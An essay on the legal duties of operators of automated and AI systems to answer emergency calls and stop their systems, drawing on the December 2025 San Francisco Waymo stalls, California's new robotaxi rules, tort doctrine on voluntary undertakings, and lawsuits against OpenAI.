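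Controlling the thing causing harm can also create a duty to help. The commentary on section 314 describes a trespasser who falls in front of a slow train. A bystander may refuse to signal the driver, but the railway is liable if its conductor sees the trespasser and lets the train roll on. In *L.S. Ayres & Co. v. Hicks* (1942), a six-year-old boy caught his fingers in a department store's escalator. The Indiana Supreme Court held that the store could be liable for the extra injury from its delay in stopping the escalator, even if it was not to blame for the accident. This is about as close as an old case comes to an operator with a remote stop button, though the decision binds only Indiana's courts.

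English courts also treat control as a reason to impose a duty to protect, but they word it narrowly. In *Poole Borough Council v GN* (2019), the UK Supreme Court listed situations in which a person must protect someone else from harm that the person did not cause. These include situations where the person has a special level of control over the source of the danger or has prevented somebody else from helping.

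The same court applied the second of these in *Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024). A driver who had crashed on black ice was warning other motorists. The police arrived, put up a warning sign, then took it down and left while the road was still icy, and a later collision there killed another driver. The claim failed partly because nothing showed that the police knew, or should have known, that the first driver would otherwise have kept warning people. A robotaxi company that tells a passer-by to stop directing traffic around its stalled car would know that the passer-by would otherwise have continued, so its defence would be much weaker.

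Some relationships carry a duty to help regardless of who caused the danger. Section 40 of the third Restatement includes carriers and their passengers, employers and their workers, and businesses open to the public and the people on their premises. A robotaxi company would probably owe this duty to a passenger who has a heart attack in the back seat. Whether it would ever extend to someone who is only using a company's chatbot is doubtful, since there are no premises. (Help that a company began voluntarily can create a duty of its own.)

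Finally, a statute can impose the duty directly, and many civil-law countries have imposed it on everyone. In France, a person who deliberately fails to help someone in danger, when they could help without risk, faces up to five years in prison and a €75,000 fine. Germany's equivalent carries up to a year in prison or a fine, and since 2017 it has also been a crime under the same section to obstruct people who are helping. An overseer in either country who watches the robot crush the visitor and doesn't press the stop button could be committing a crime.

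These duties mainly concern physical harm, so they do little for the invoice company's vendors, whose loss is purely financial. If a vendor phones on a Friday evening to report that the company has paid the same bill four times, the company probably has no legal duty to have someone available to answer, unless its contract promises that. It would still be foolish not to, because it is losing its own money.

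### Can an operator be on call for everyone?

Operators can reasonably object to wider duties. A system may have millions of users, who use it in ways nobody planned, and a company can't protect them all from every consequence. If someone uses a writing assistant to draft a threatening letter, its operator can't be expected to protect the recipient. A duty to help whoever asks would also burden small firms most, and they might respond by offering nothing.

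In some cases, only the operator can help. A firefighter may need the company's staff to move a driverless car that has no steering wheel. By contrast, once a threatening letter has left a writing assistant, the assistant's operator has no more power over it than anyone else. The fewer people who can stop a system, the stronger the case for requiring one of them to respond to a call for help.

The reply seems right, but it supports only a limited duty. An insurer pays whatever the cause, whereas an operator with a duty of care only has to make reasonable efforts to stop its own system once it knows of the danger. If the customer has a working stop button, the operator can reasonably do less. The cost of staffing a phone overnight is a real problem for a small business, but the business can avoid it cheaply by switching the system off when nobody is there to answer. California's robotaxi rules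 in effect take this approach by tying the phone line's hours to the hours when the cars are on the road.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an off-site worker to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests for confirmation came in so fast that a backlog formed. Some cars waited in traffic for an answer. Waymo had introduced the check as a precaution early in its deployment and had not yet adapted it to the deployment's current scale.

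Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for state legislators. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie resorted to texting Waymo's chief executive, an option few people who need a robotaxi moved have. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) quotes a message from 5:46 p.m. about a car blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire.

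At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, according to the SFCTA, the city's transportation authority. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire. The authority also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that is probably the number of stops, not cars, since one car can stop many times in an evening.

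Waymo's representative initially told a state commission that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", but declined to say how many cars had stalled or to give a timeline, citing trade secrets (Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026)). In a filing with the state's utilities regulator, Waymo points out that without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain the car needed the help it received. That is a fair caution about the total of 1,593, but it doesn't affect the 53-minute call.

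Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". The cars stopped and requested help, as their designers intended. Stopping is tolerably safe for one car on a quiet street, but hazardous when hundreds do it at once. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff who helped one car at a time may have been unable to clear the jam.

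Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It has since changed the software to give cars information about regional outages and let them make more decisions on their own. At a hearing in March, city supervisors doubted that the promised changes were enough, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

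### What California now requires

California had already passed a law on this problem, section 38751 of the Vehicle Code (reproduced by FindLaw), but it did not take effect until July 1, 2026. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) added matching rules to its permit conditions in April 2026. Both the law and the rules place the duties on the "manufacturer", meaning the company with the permit to run the cars.

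The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to keep a dedicated phone line for emergency officials whenever one of its cars is on a public road. Remote staff who know the car's situation must answer within 30 seconds. Each car also needs a two-way voice device so that an official standing next to it can reach those staff within the same time.

The remote staff must be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or move it as the official directs. Read literally, the "or" might let a company offer only the first of these, which is useless if the car has already stopped in front of an ambulance. The rule doesn't require a car to have an override system for someone on the scene, but if it has one, the company must let police and firefighters use it and must train them. Waymo's cars have such a system, while its rival Zoox builds cars without a steering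 wheel.

Officials can also declare an emergency no-go zone by sending the company a message with the location and an initial duration. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area. The DMV goes further in its announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), saying that cars inside the zone must leave and no others may enter. But the two-minute limit applies only to issuing the direction, so a car stuck in a jam could still be inside the zone half an hour later without the company missing the deadline.

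Only emergency officials have these rights. A bus driver stuck behind a stalled robotaxi, or a wheelchair user who finds one blocking a kerb ramp, can call customer service like anyone else. To enforce the rules, the DMV can now reduce a company's fleet, area or hours, where previously it could only suspend or revoke the permit. Police can issue a notice when a robotaxi breaks a traffic rule, but according to the legislators' briefing, the notice carries no specified penalty.

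The rules did not prevent further trouble. On July 4, three days after they took effect, a "traffic breakdown" led Supervisor Bilal Mahmood to demand an explanation, according to KQED, and the mayor wrote to the state about Waymo.

### How many people a phone line needs

Whether a company can answer within 30 seconds depends on how many staff it has on duty and how many calls arrive together. Call centres estimate this with the Erlang C model, which assumes that calls arrive at random, that their lengths follow an exponential distribution, and that nobody hangs up before being answered.

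Suppose a robotaxi company receives 100 calls an hour, and each takes three minutes on average. The workload is

*a* = 100 × 3 ÷ 60 = 5

which means that five people would be busy the whole time if calls arrived in a perfectly even stream. They don't, so some callers have to wait. With *N* staff, where *N* is greater than *a*, the chance of having to wait is

*P* = *X* ÷ (1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*ᴺ⁻¹/(*N* − 1)! + *X*), where *X* = (*a*ᴺ/*N*!) × *N*/(*N* − *a*)

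and the average wait, counting callers who get through at once, is

average wait = *P* × 3 minutes ÷ (*N* − *a*)

With six staff, *P* is about 0.59 and the average wait is about 1.8 minutes (0.59 × 3 ÷ 1). With eight, *P* falls to 0.17 and the average wait falls to about 10 seconds (0.17 × 3 ÷ 3 minutes).

| Staff on duty | Average wait | Callers who wait more than 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.8 minutes | 50% |
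| 7 | 29 seconds | 23% |
| 8 | 10 seconds | 10% |
| 11 | Under 1 second | 0.6% |

The last column matters more for the California rule, which limits the wait on each call, not the average. Eight staff would keep the average wait to 10 seconds, but one caller in ten would still wait longer than the rule allows. The company would need 11 staff to bring that below one in a hundred.

If calls triple to 300 an hour, eight staff can finish only 8 × 20 = 160 of them, so the queue grows by 140 every hour. After the first hour, a new caller has about 140 people ahead and waits 140 ÷ 160 of an hour, or nearly 53 minutes. These figures are invented, so the match with the San Francisco dispatcher's wait is a coincidence, but the example shows how quickly such a wait can develop on a phone line that works well on most days. Eight staff also fall behind if calls stay at 100 an hour but harder problems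 make each one last six minutes.

About 19 staff would bring the average wait back to 11 seconds at the higher rate. No company will keep 11 extra people idle every evening in case of a power cut, so the operator needs trained reserves it can call in within minutes. It should also give emergency officials their own queue. Dispatchers made only 31 calls that night, which a few dedicated staff could have handled, so Waymo's staff were presumably busy with requests from the cars.

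The best remedy may be to reduce the number of calls. One command that tells every car in the area to pull over can replace hundreds of separate conversations. The model's assumption that calls are independent was badly wrong in the San Francisco case, because a single power cut disrupted all the cars at once. An operator that plans from its average week will fail to account for simultaneous calls like these.

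An early version of a California bill, SB 1246, required one remote worker for every five robotaxis. Waymo has about one for every 43, so with its whole fleet out it would have needed 600 workers instead of 70. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026) cites research by Bogg and Birrell, who found that people supervise best with about five vehicles each. Supervisors could handle brief surges of up to nine before their performance dropped significantly, and with only three they began to meddle and mistook normal driving for faults. But Bogg and Birrell studied people who watch cars continuously, whereas Waymo's workers answer requests, so a ratio based on that research doesn't fit them well.

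The Reason Foundation objects in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* that a fixed ratio doesn't account for measures such as requests per hour or per mile. It is right on this point, because the wait depends on the number of calls, and better software can halve the calls without changing the number of cars. The committee recommended deleting the ratio and waiting to see whether companies met the 30-second rule.

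### Who should move a stalled car

The power cut also left a dispute about who should move a car that remote staff can't. Wang (2026), in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*, reports that city officials said people had to move more than 60 Waymo cars by hand that night. In its filing, Waymo mentions two that emergency crews moved. The figures are compatible, because the SFCTA's count of at least 63 includes "at least two" moved by emergency crews, and presumably Waymo's own people or tow trucks fetched most of the others. The SFCTA's count works out to about one retrieval for every 25 long stops, so prompt remote help might have been enough for most of the cars.

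Cities still object to having to retrieve any stalled robotaxis themselves. In *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, a piece for the League of California Cities, Conklin (2026) complains that companies had no obligation to send anyone, which could leave local crews to handle the problem. Firefighters and police told the March hearing that they had struggled to move the stalled cars, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo stresses that it has trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its vehicles. The training helps when a car must be moved quickly, but it also means that public employees do part of the company's work during emergencies.

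The legislature largely sided with the cities. Governor Newsom signed SB 1246 on September 30, 2026, and its duties start on July 1, 2028. According to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), companies will have to send a "local incident technician" immediately after a crash or certain other incidents, or when an emergency official or 911 dispatcher asks for one. If a failure affects the whole fleet and may create a hazard, companies must also tell the affected cities where their cars are and what condition they are in. Traffic and parking officers will gain the same rights as other emergency officials.

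The law doesn't set a time by which a technician must arrive. An early version gave technicians ten minutes regardless of traffic, according to the Reason Foundation. The transportation committee thought any fixed limit unreasonable because nobody can predict traffic, and the final law leaves the DMV to write guidelines on reasonable times. However, a company can face a penalty of up to $10,000 per vehicle if a car blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes after officials ask for a technician, as the SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. This seems a sensible compromise because the company can choose how to clear the road and pays only if it fails, though half an hour is still a long time for an ambulance to wait.

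Another provision requires enough "communications capacity" for the maximum number of remote sessions at once. If that means only network capacity, every car could connect but still have to wait for a person, much as in December 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance also warned in *SB 1246* (2026), its analysis of the bill as amended in June, that the definition of a fleetwide failure could cover a fault in just a few cars and overwhelm dispatchers with notices.

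Other states have no comparable law yet. In July 2026, however, the federal road safety agency told developers that it saw a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). A bill in Congress would require a 24-hour emergency hotline nationwide, but it is unlikely to pass this session.

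### Reaching a person behind a chatbot

When a customer-service chatbot cancels the wrong flight, the customer can be in a similar position to the dispatcher on hold, though with less at stake. Few laws give that customer a right to reach a human. Article 50 of the EU AI Act is about telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, and Article 26 requires support for the operator's own overseers, not for customers.

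EU financial services are an exception. Under Directive (EU) 2023/2673, which has applied since June 19, 2026, consumers arranging a loan, insurance or similar contract at a distance can ask to deal with a person if the firm uses a chatbot or another automated tool to explain it. They have this right before they enter the contract, but afterwards only "in justified cases". This limit is odd because customers are more likely to need help once something has gone wrong. If an automated system refuses a loan on its own, Article 22 of the GDPR may give the applicant a separate right to human review.

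Spain's Law 10/2025 on customer service goes further, and companies have until the end of December 2026 to comply. It covers large companies, as well as suppliers of basic services such as energy and phone lines, whatever their size. Customers can insist on speaking to a person, and companies should answer 95% of such calls within three minutes. To meet this target, the company in the staffing example would need seven employees per shift instead of six, because with six, about 22% of callers would wait longer than three minutes.

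American rules are patchier. In a 2023 report on chatbots in banking, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned that customers could get stuck in loops with no way to reach a person, and that a bank might break existing law as a result. A 2025 Senate bill, the Keep Call Centers in America Act, would let callers ask for a transfer to a human agent in the United States. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbot companies to have a procedure for referring users with suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, but doesn't require them to employ anyone to provide that help.

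Where no law applies, a business can still avoid the worst failures cheaply. Customers shouldn't have to rely on the chatbot to pass on a request for a person, because it may misinterpret the request or fail to forward it. A typed "stop" is a poor shutdown control for the same reason. A fixed button or a printed phone number for reaching a person avoids this problem. Certain subjects, such as a medicine dose or a payment to the wrong account, should go to a person even if the customer doesn't ask. That person also needs permission to change the result.

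## When past voluntary help creates a continuing duty

The invoice company may close the weekend phone line that it voluntarily staffed for a year, but it should not do so without warning. In the United States and England, a business that voluntarily began helping can usually stop. It may be liable, though, if the way it stops leaves people worse off than if it had never helped, typically because they had come to depend on the help and nobody warned them. This rule is part of negligence law and mostly covers physical harm, so the company's vendors, who stand to lose only money, would usually need a claim in contract or consumer law.

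### When help becomes a duty

American courts usually start from two sections of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. Section 323, as quoted in the Kansas case *Cunningham v. Braum's Ice Cream*, protects the person who receives the help. Anyone who undertakes a service, paid or unpaid, that they should recognise as necessary to protect someone else must perform it with reasonable care. They are liable for physical harm caused by their carelessness if it increased the risk, or if the other person was harmed because they relied on the service. Lawyers call such help a voluntary undertaking.

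Section 324A, which the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Bjerke v. Johnson* reproduces, extends the protection to third parties. It also allows the duty to arise when the helper has taken over a duty the customer owed to the third party. For example, a warehouse owner has to keep its workers reasonably safe. If a robot operator takes over watching the robots at night, it may owe care to those workers even if they have never heard of the operator.

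The third Restatement replaces these rules with sections 42 and 43. Under these sections, it is enough that the helper knows, or should know, that the service will reduce a risk of physical harm. They also define "increased" risk as risk higher than it would have been without any undertaking.

That baseline excludes many claims. Suppose a warehouse robot with no remote stop injures somebody once in 100 years on average. A carelessly run night line reduces that to once in 150 years, and a careful one would reduce it to once in 300. Because the careless line has still reduced the risk, an injured worker would need to show that someone relied on it. Delaware courts have been stricter about increased risk under the older section 324A, requiring "a physical change to the environment or material alteration of the circumstances". A remote worker who locks the robot's local stop button has made such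 a change, but one who takes a call and forgets about it probably has not.

In *Roe v. Kansas Dept. of SRS*, the Kansas Court of Appeals held that the duty extends only as far as the undertaking and covers only physical harm to a person or property. For example, an operator that has only ever answered calls about robots hasn't undertaken to watch the cameras.

The official commentary on section 323 allows a helper to stop at any time, for any reason, unless the help has left the other person worse off. Section 44 of the third Restatement is stricter about a helper who has taken charge of a helpless person. If that person seems to be in imminent danger of serious physical harm, the helper must take reasonable care about the danger before leaving. A control-room worker who has started to free a visitor pinned by a robot therefore can't log off at the end of a shift without first taking reasonable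 care to protect the visitor.

### A gate, a watchman and a lighthouse

One of the cases closest to safety controls is *Mercer v South Eastern and Chatham Railway* (1922). An English railway company kept a pedestrian gate at a level crossing locked when trains were passing, although no law required it to. When an employee left the gate unlocked, Mercer, who knew the practice, thought the line was clear and was hit by a train. The judge accepted that it might seem harsh to hold a company responsible for not doing something it never had to do, but reasoned that the company should have expected people who knew its practice to draw conclusions from an unlocked gate, and that it could have put up a notice.

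Software has many signals that people rely on for safety. An agent's dashboard might have a green light to show that a person is monitoring the agent, which staff switch off when they go home. If they forget one evening, a customer who trusts the light may leave the agent running unattended and be less safe than if there had been no light.

In the Sixth Circuit case *Erie R. Co. v. Stewart* (1930), the claimant, Stewart, was a passenger in a gas company's truck when a train hit it at a busy crossing in Cleveland. The railway voluntarily employed a watchman there, but he was in his shanty or just outside it and gave no warning until it was too late. Stewart knew about the watchman and had taken his absence from the road as a sign that it was safe to cross.

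The court held that the railway had to use reasonable care to see that such reliance was not "converted into a trap". A company would be responsible if it performed the service negligently or abandoned it without notice. The railway did not explain the watchman's silence, so the trial judge could treat negligence as established without leaving the question to the jury. A court might do the same with an operator whose night line rang unanswered, if the operator can't say who was on duty or why they didn't pick up.

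The judges disagreed about what a railway owes travellers who had never heard of its watchman. The majority thought such a traveller would probably have to show that the crossing needed one. Judge Tuttle, who agreed with the result, thought a railway with a publicly known custom of giving warnings owes them to every traveller, because it can't tell who is relying on the custom. The disagreement matters to bystanders such as a firefighter new to a city, who may not know that a robotaxi company there has always answered its phone. Section 43 would help a little because it also covers reliance by someone else, such as the dispatcher who told the firefighter to phone the company and wait.

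*Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955) is the closest case to a neglected shutdown control. The light went out at a Coast Guard lighthouse on Chandeleur Island, a barge under tow ran aground, and seawater spoiled its cargo. The owners alleged that nobody had checked the light for more than three weeks. The US Supreme Court let the claim go ahead by five votes to four. The Coast Guard did not have to run a lighthouse, but once sailors relied on it, the Coast Guard had to take care to keep the light working, to find out if it failed, and then to repair it or warn people.

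The duty to discover a failure is the one operators are most likely to overlook. A remote stop can fail without anyone noticing, just as a light can go out on an island that nobody visits. If an operator gives its customers a remote stop as a favour and never tests it, the operator may be in the Coast Guard's position if the stop fails when someone needs it.

Paying another firm to do the work may narrow the duty. In *Pippin v. Chicago Housing Authority* (1979), the Illinois Supreme Court found that a housing authority had no independent duty to protect people on its premises from criminals. By voluntarily hiring a guard company, it took on only a duty to choose that company carefully. The guards could be liable for careless work. An operator that hires a call centre to answer at night might likewise owe customers only a duty to choose the call centre carefully, as long as it doesn't present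 the service as its own.

### Why English law is narrower

English courts mainly ask whether the helper assumed responsibility towards the claimant or made matters worse. The answer can depend on what the helper said, as two cases about emergency calls show. In *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), an ambulance took about 40 minutes to reach a woman with a severe asthma attack, while staff repeatedly assured callers that it was on its way. Without those assurances, her doctor would have arranged for her to go to hospital by car. The court held the ambulance service liable. In *Michael v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2015), a woman phoned to report that her former partner had threatened to kill her. The call handler told her only that the call would go to the neighbouring police force, and did not promise how quickly officers would come. The partner killed her before they arrived, and the UK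 Supreme Court held by a majority that the police had owed her no duty in negligence.

An operator's staff should be careful about telling a caller "I'm stopping it now", because the caller will probably hang up and stop looking for the plug. Saying "I'll pass this on, but please use the red button if you can reach it" creates less reliance and is also better safety advice.

Later decisions have kept the duty narrow. *Public Authorities and Negligence* (McCann, 2024) places *Tindall* among rulings that include *HXA v Surrey County Council* (2023). In *HXA*, the Supreme Court held that councils had not assumed responsibility for protecting children merely by investigating and monitoring their families. By analogy, an operator that looks into a complaint about its system has not necessarily assumed responsibility for fixing it.

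The UK Supreme Court's decision in *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024), the case in which police took down their warning sign and left an icy road, also depended partly on whether the police had assumed responsibility towards other drivers. The court found that they had not. The road was as icy as before the sign went up, and there was no evidence that the drivers in the later collision had seen the sign or relied on it, whereas Mercer knew about the gate.

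The court accepted for the first time that a person who foreseeably stops someone else's warning or rescue can be liable, but this principle didn't help the claimant on the facts. *Unforeseeably Making Matters Worse* points out that the driver who had been warning others told the call handler about the ice but not about his warnings. An operator's call records could therefore decide a similar case. If a caller says that a colleague is standing by to cut the power, and the operator's staff reply that this won't be necessary, the staff can hardly claim later that they didn't know about the colleague.

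Doughty Street Chambers, whose barristers represented the claimant, call the judgment a welcome change of direction. The claimant lost the appeal, so that description is generous, but the new principle could matter a lot to operators that tell people to stand back from their machines.

English law is more generous about purely financial loss. Since *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), an assumption of responsibility can cover such loss if the claimant reasonably relied on it. A customer who loses money when a stop line fails to respond might have a negligence claim in England that section 323 would not support in America, though the contract between the parties may well exclude that claim.

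### Contract, consumer law and public bodies

A habit of voluntary help can also affect what a contract means. American commercial law distinguishes between course of performance, which is how the parties have behaved under the current contract, and course of dealing, which is how they behaved under earlier ones. The Uniform Commercial Code defines both for sales of goods, and courts apply similar ideas to services. If an operator answers a customer's night calls for a year and the customer then renews the annual contract, those calls may help a court decide what "support" means in the new one.

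A clear written term usually prevails over past practice. If the contract limits support to office hours, answering calls at night for a year doesn't change that limit. The customer could argue that the operator waived it, but under the Code a party can normally withdraw a waiver for the future by giving reasonable notice, unless the other side has relied on it so heavily that withdrawal would be unjust.

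Estoppel stops a person from going back on a promise that someone else has relied on. In the United States, section 90 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts allows a court to enforce such a promise even if nothing was given in exchange, provided the reliance was foreseeable and only enforcement can avoid injustice. The court may limit the remedy. Estoppel still requires a promise, and answering the phone every night is weaker evidence of one than an account manager's email saying "call us any time".

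In England, promissory estoppel is generally only a defence. If the operator had told customers that night calls were free and later billed them for the year, they could rely on estoppel to refuse to pay, but not to sue over the calls having stopped.

Consumer law covers what a business tells people, so it can apply even when no one has been physically injured. An operator that advertises a "24-hour emergency stop" but staffs it only until 6 p.m. is making a false statement. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under this kind of law. They allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe even though its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists the states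 as Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, and notes that their separate complaints share large identical passages. The allegations concern design and marketing, and none depends on OpenAI having withdrawn help, but the same laws would apply to an operator that closed its stop line and left the advertisement on its website.

In England, a public body's promise or settled practice can also create a "legitimate expectation" that the courts will protect. In *ex parte Coughlan* (1999), a health authority had promised severely disabled residents a home for life, and the Court of Appeal stopped it from closing the building. In the *GCHQ* case (1984), the government had a long practice of consulting trade unions. This would have entitled them to consultation before the government banned them from its intelligence centre, but national security outweighed that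 entitlement. A promise must be "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification", and the evidence of a practice must be equally clear.

Suppose a council has let benefit claimants phone to pause an automated decision, and now wants to end the practice. If the practice was settled and well known, a court might require the council to consult claimants first, or at least warn them. If the council failed to do so, the court would normally set aside the decision to end the practice rather than award damages. The rule doesn't apply to a company acting in a private capacity.

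### Public safety commitments

If a person hurt by an AI system sued over a company's public safety promise, a negligence claim would usually fail because a promise on its own isn't an undertaking. In *Bell v. Hutsell* (2011), parents had told their son that there was to be no alcohol at his party, but guests allegedly drank there and one of them died. The Illinois Supreme Court held that the parents weren't liable under sections 323 to 324A because they had stated an intention but done nothing to carry it out.

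Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, which would require them to accept shutdown, is an even weaker basis for a continuing duty. THE Journal reported in September 2026 that Microsoft wasn't yet using the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027, so nobody could reasonably have relied on the draft as a description of a product on sale.

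The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has more substance. It is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Once they do, they will have begun to act, and they will no longer be able to defeat a claim by citing *Bell* alone. A claimant would still have to show that careless work by a safety team increased the risk, or that somebody relied on the company's undertaking. Reliance may be hard to show, because few people injured by an AI agent will have read the Accord.

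Outside auditors may face a greater risk of liability than the companies that hire them. In the 1960s, the Illinois Supreme Court held an insurer liable to injured workers for careless safety inspections it had made for free at their employer's site. An auditor who carelessly tests a shutdown control and certifies that it works does something similar, and the operator may well have stopped its own testing because of the certificate.

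Consumer law suits these promises better. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a business misleads consumers if it claims to be bound by a code of conduct and then breaks a firm, verifiable commitment in that code, provided the breach would be likely to affect a consumer's decision. A promise that an outside auditor tests the company's stop control every quarter would qualify if the company advertised that it was bound by a code containing it, but "We take safety seriously" would be too vague.

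### The suits against OpenAI

Claimants have started to argue negligent undertaking against an AI company, but no court has yet ruled on it. The best-known case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, was brought by the parents of a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. Their amended complaint lists seven claims, which cover defective design, failure to warn, unfair competition and wrongful death, but not negligent undertaking. In the California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a judge issued a procedural order on February 3 that *Raine* and several similar suits proceed together.

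A later complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI* (2026), does name negligent undertaking as its last claim. California follows section 324A, according to Advocate Magazine's *Absent a special relationship between plaintiff and defendant*. Lines will therefore have to identify a protective service that OpenAI took on and show that OpenAI performed it carelessly, causing physical harm. Lines must also prove either increased risk, reliance or a duty taken over from someone else.

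The lawsuits over the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, seem to fit the theory better. On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, most of them at a secondary school. According to the complaints, as described in The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), OpenAI's automated system had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account about eight months earlier for "gun violence activity and attack planning". A safety team recommended telling the police, but the company's leaders overruled it. OpenAI closed the account, and Van Rootselaar then opened another.

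OpenAI disputes part of this version of events, including who made the decision, and says the case did not meet its threshold for a referral. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has publicly apologised for not reporting the account.

Families, survivors, the local school district and the provincial government have now filed 41 suits against OpenAI. The province alleges negligence, a defective product, and aiding and abetting a mass shooting (Narcity, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). Much of the argument about duty, however, has concerned a different rule, which requires California psychotherapists to act to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens. OpenAI replied in November that it is not a therapist (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). It also argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots and that ChatGPT is a service, not a product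 (Infobae, 2026, *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo*).

If the claimants argued voluntary undertaking, their best point would be that OpenAI had done far more than the parents in *Bell*. It had built a system for finding dangerous users, employed people to review what it found, and set a threshold for calling the police. But the school would have been in the same danger if OpenAI had never looked, so it is hard to say that a careless review increased the risk. Reliance is just as hard to show, because nobody in the town knew about the review. The claimants might argue, by analogy with the principle accepted in *Tindall*, that the leaders prevented a rescue when they overruled the safety team. A court could easily answer that the safety team and its leaders were one company making one decision.

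No court has decided any of this. The ruling of December 3, 2026 ordered most of the shooter's chat logs to be made public, with narrow redactions, and did not concern OpenAI's duty (CityNews, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). The judge is due to hear on December 17 whether the cases should move to British Columbia, where OpenAI says they belong because they raise questions of local law and policy (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). If they move, there may be no California ruling on duty.

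### A night line that goes silent

Suppose a firm runs AI agents for 60 business customers. Some pay bills, and others control the customers' warehouse robots. The contracts promise support from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. For a year, the firm's night engineers have also answered the phone and halted any agent on request, usually within ten minutes. On March 1, the firm moves these engineers to the day shift without telling anyone.

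One customer, a wholesaler, used to have a night technician who could halt its payment agent within 40 minutes. The wholesaler moved the technician to days because the firm's phone line worked well. At 11 p.m. on March 9, the agent starts sending one wrong payment of €400 every minute. A manager notices at 11:20 and phones the line, but nobody answers, and the agent runs until 7 a.m.

| Who halts the agent | When | Wrong payments |
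|---|---|---|
| The firm's night engineers | 11:30 p.m. | 30 × €400 = €12,000 |
| The wholesaler's own technician | Midnight | 60 × €400 = €24,000 |
| Nobody until morning | 7 a.m. | 480 × €400 = €192,000 |

If the night line had become part of the contract, the wholesaler could claim €180,000, the difference between the first and last rows. If its complaint is only that nobody warned it, the fair comparison is with what would have happened if it had kept the technician, which gives €168,000. Both figures assume that none of the money comes back.

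On the same night, a robot at another customer's warehouse starts driving erratically. The shift manager phones the line, as on two earlier occasions, and waits for an answer instead of clearing the aisle. The robot breaks a worker's leg.

| Route | The injured worker | The wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary undertaking (US) | Strong, because the shift manager relied on the line | Fails, because the loss is purely financial |
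| Assumption of responsibility (England) | Arguable from the year's practice, though nobody gave an assurance that night | Arguable, unless the contract excludes it |
| Course of performance or dealing | None; the worker has no contract with the firm | Weak against the written support hours |
| Estoppel | None | Possible in the US if someone at the firm made a promise; only a defence in England |
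| Misleading statements | Unlikely to help | Good if the firm advertised night cover and the law protects business customers |
| Legitimate expectation | Only if the operator is a public body | Only if the operator is a public body |

The worker has a better claim than the wholesaler, even though the firm had dealt with the wholesaler for a year and never with the worker. Unlike the worker, the wholesaler could have asked for night cover in its contract.

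The shift manager also made a mistake by waiting, as the firm would certainly argue, but one email in January could still have prevented both losses. How far the manager's mistake reduces or defeats the worker's claim depends on causation and shared fault.

### How to withdraw help safely

The law sets no standard notice period for ending voluntary help, so the operator has to work out what is reasonable from what its customers need. The firm with the night line could do it this way:

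1. Find out who depends on the line. The call log for the past year gives the names of people who have used it. Others, like the wholesaler, may have changed their staffing because of it and never called, so the firm should ask all 60 customers.
2. Give written notice with a date and a plain description of what will end. It should go to the people who make the calls as well as those who sign the contracts, since a night-shift manager may never see a letter to the finance department.
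3. Allow enough time for the slowest customer with a serious risk. If hiring and training a night technician takes twelve weeks, two weeks' notice is too short for a warehouse full of robots, though it may be plenty for an agent that sorts mail.
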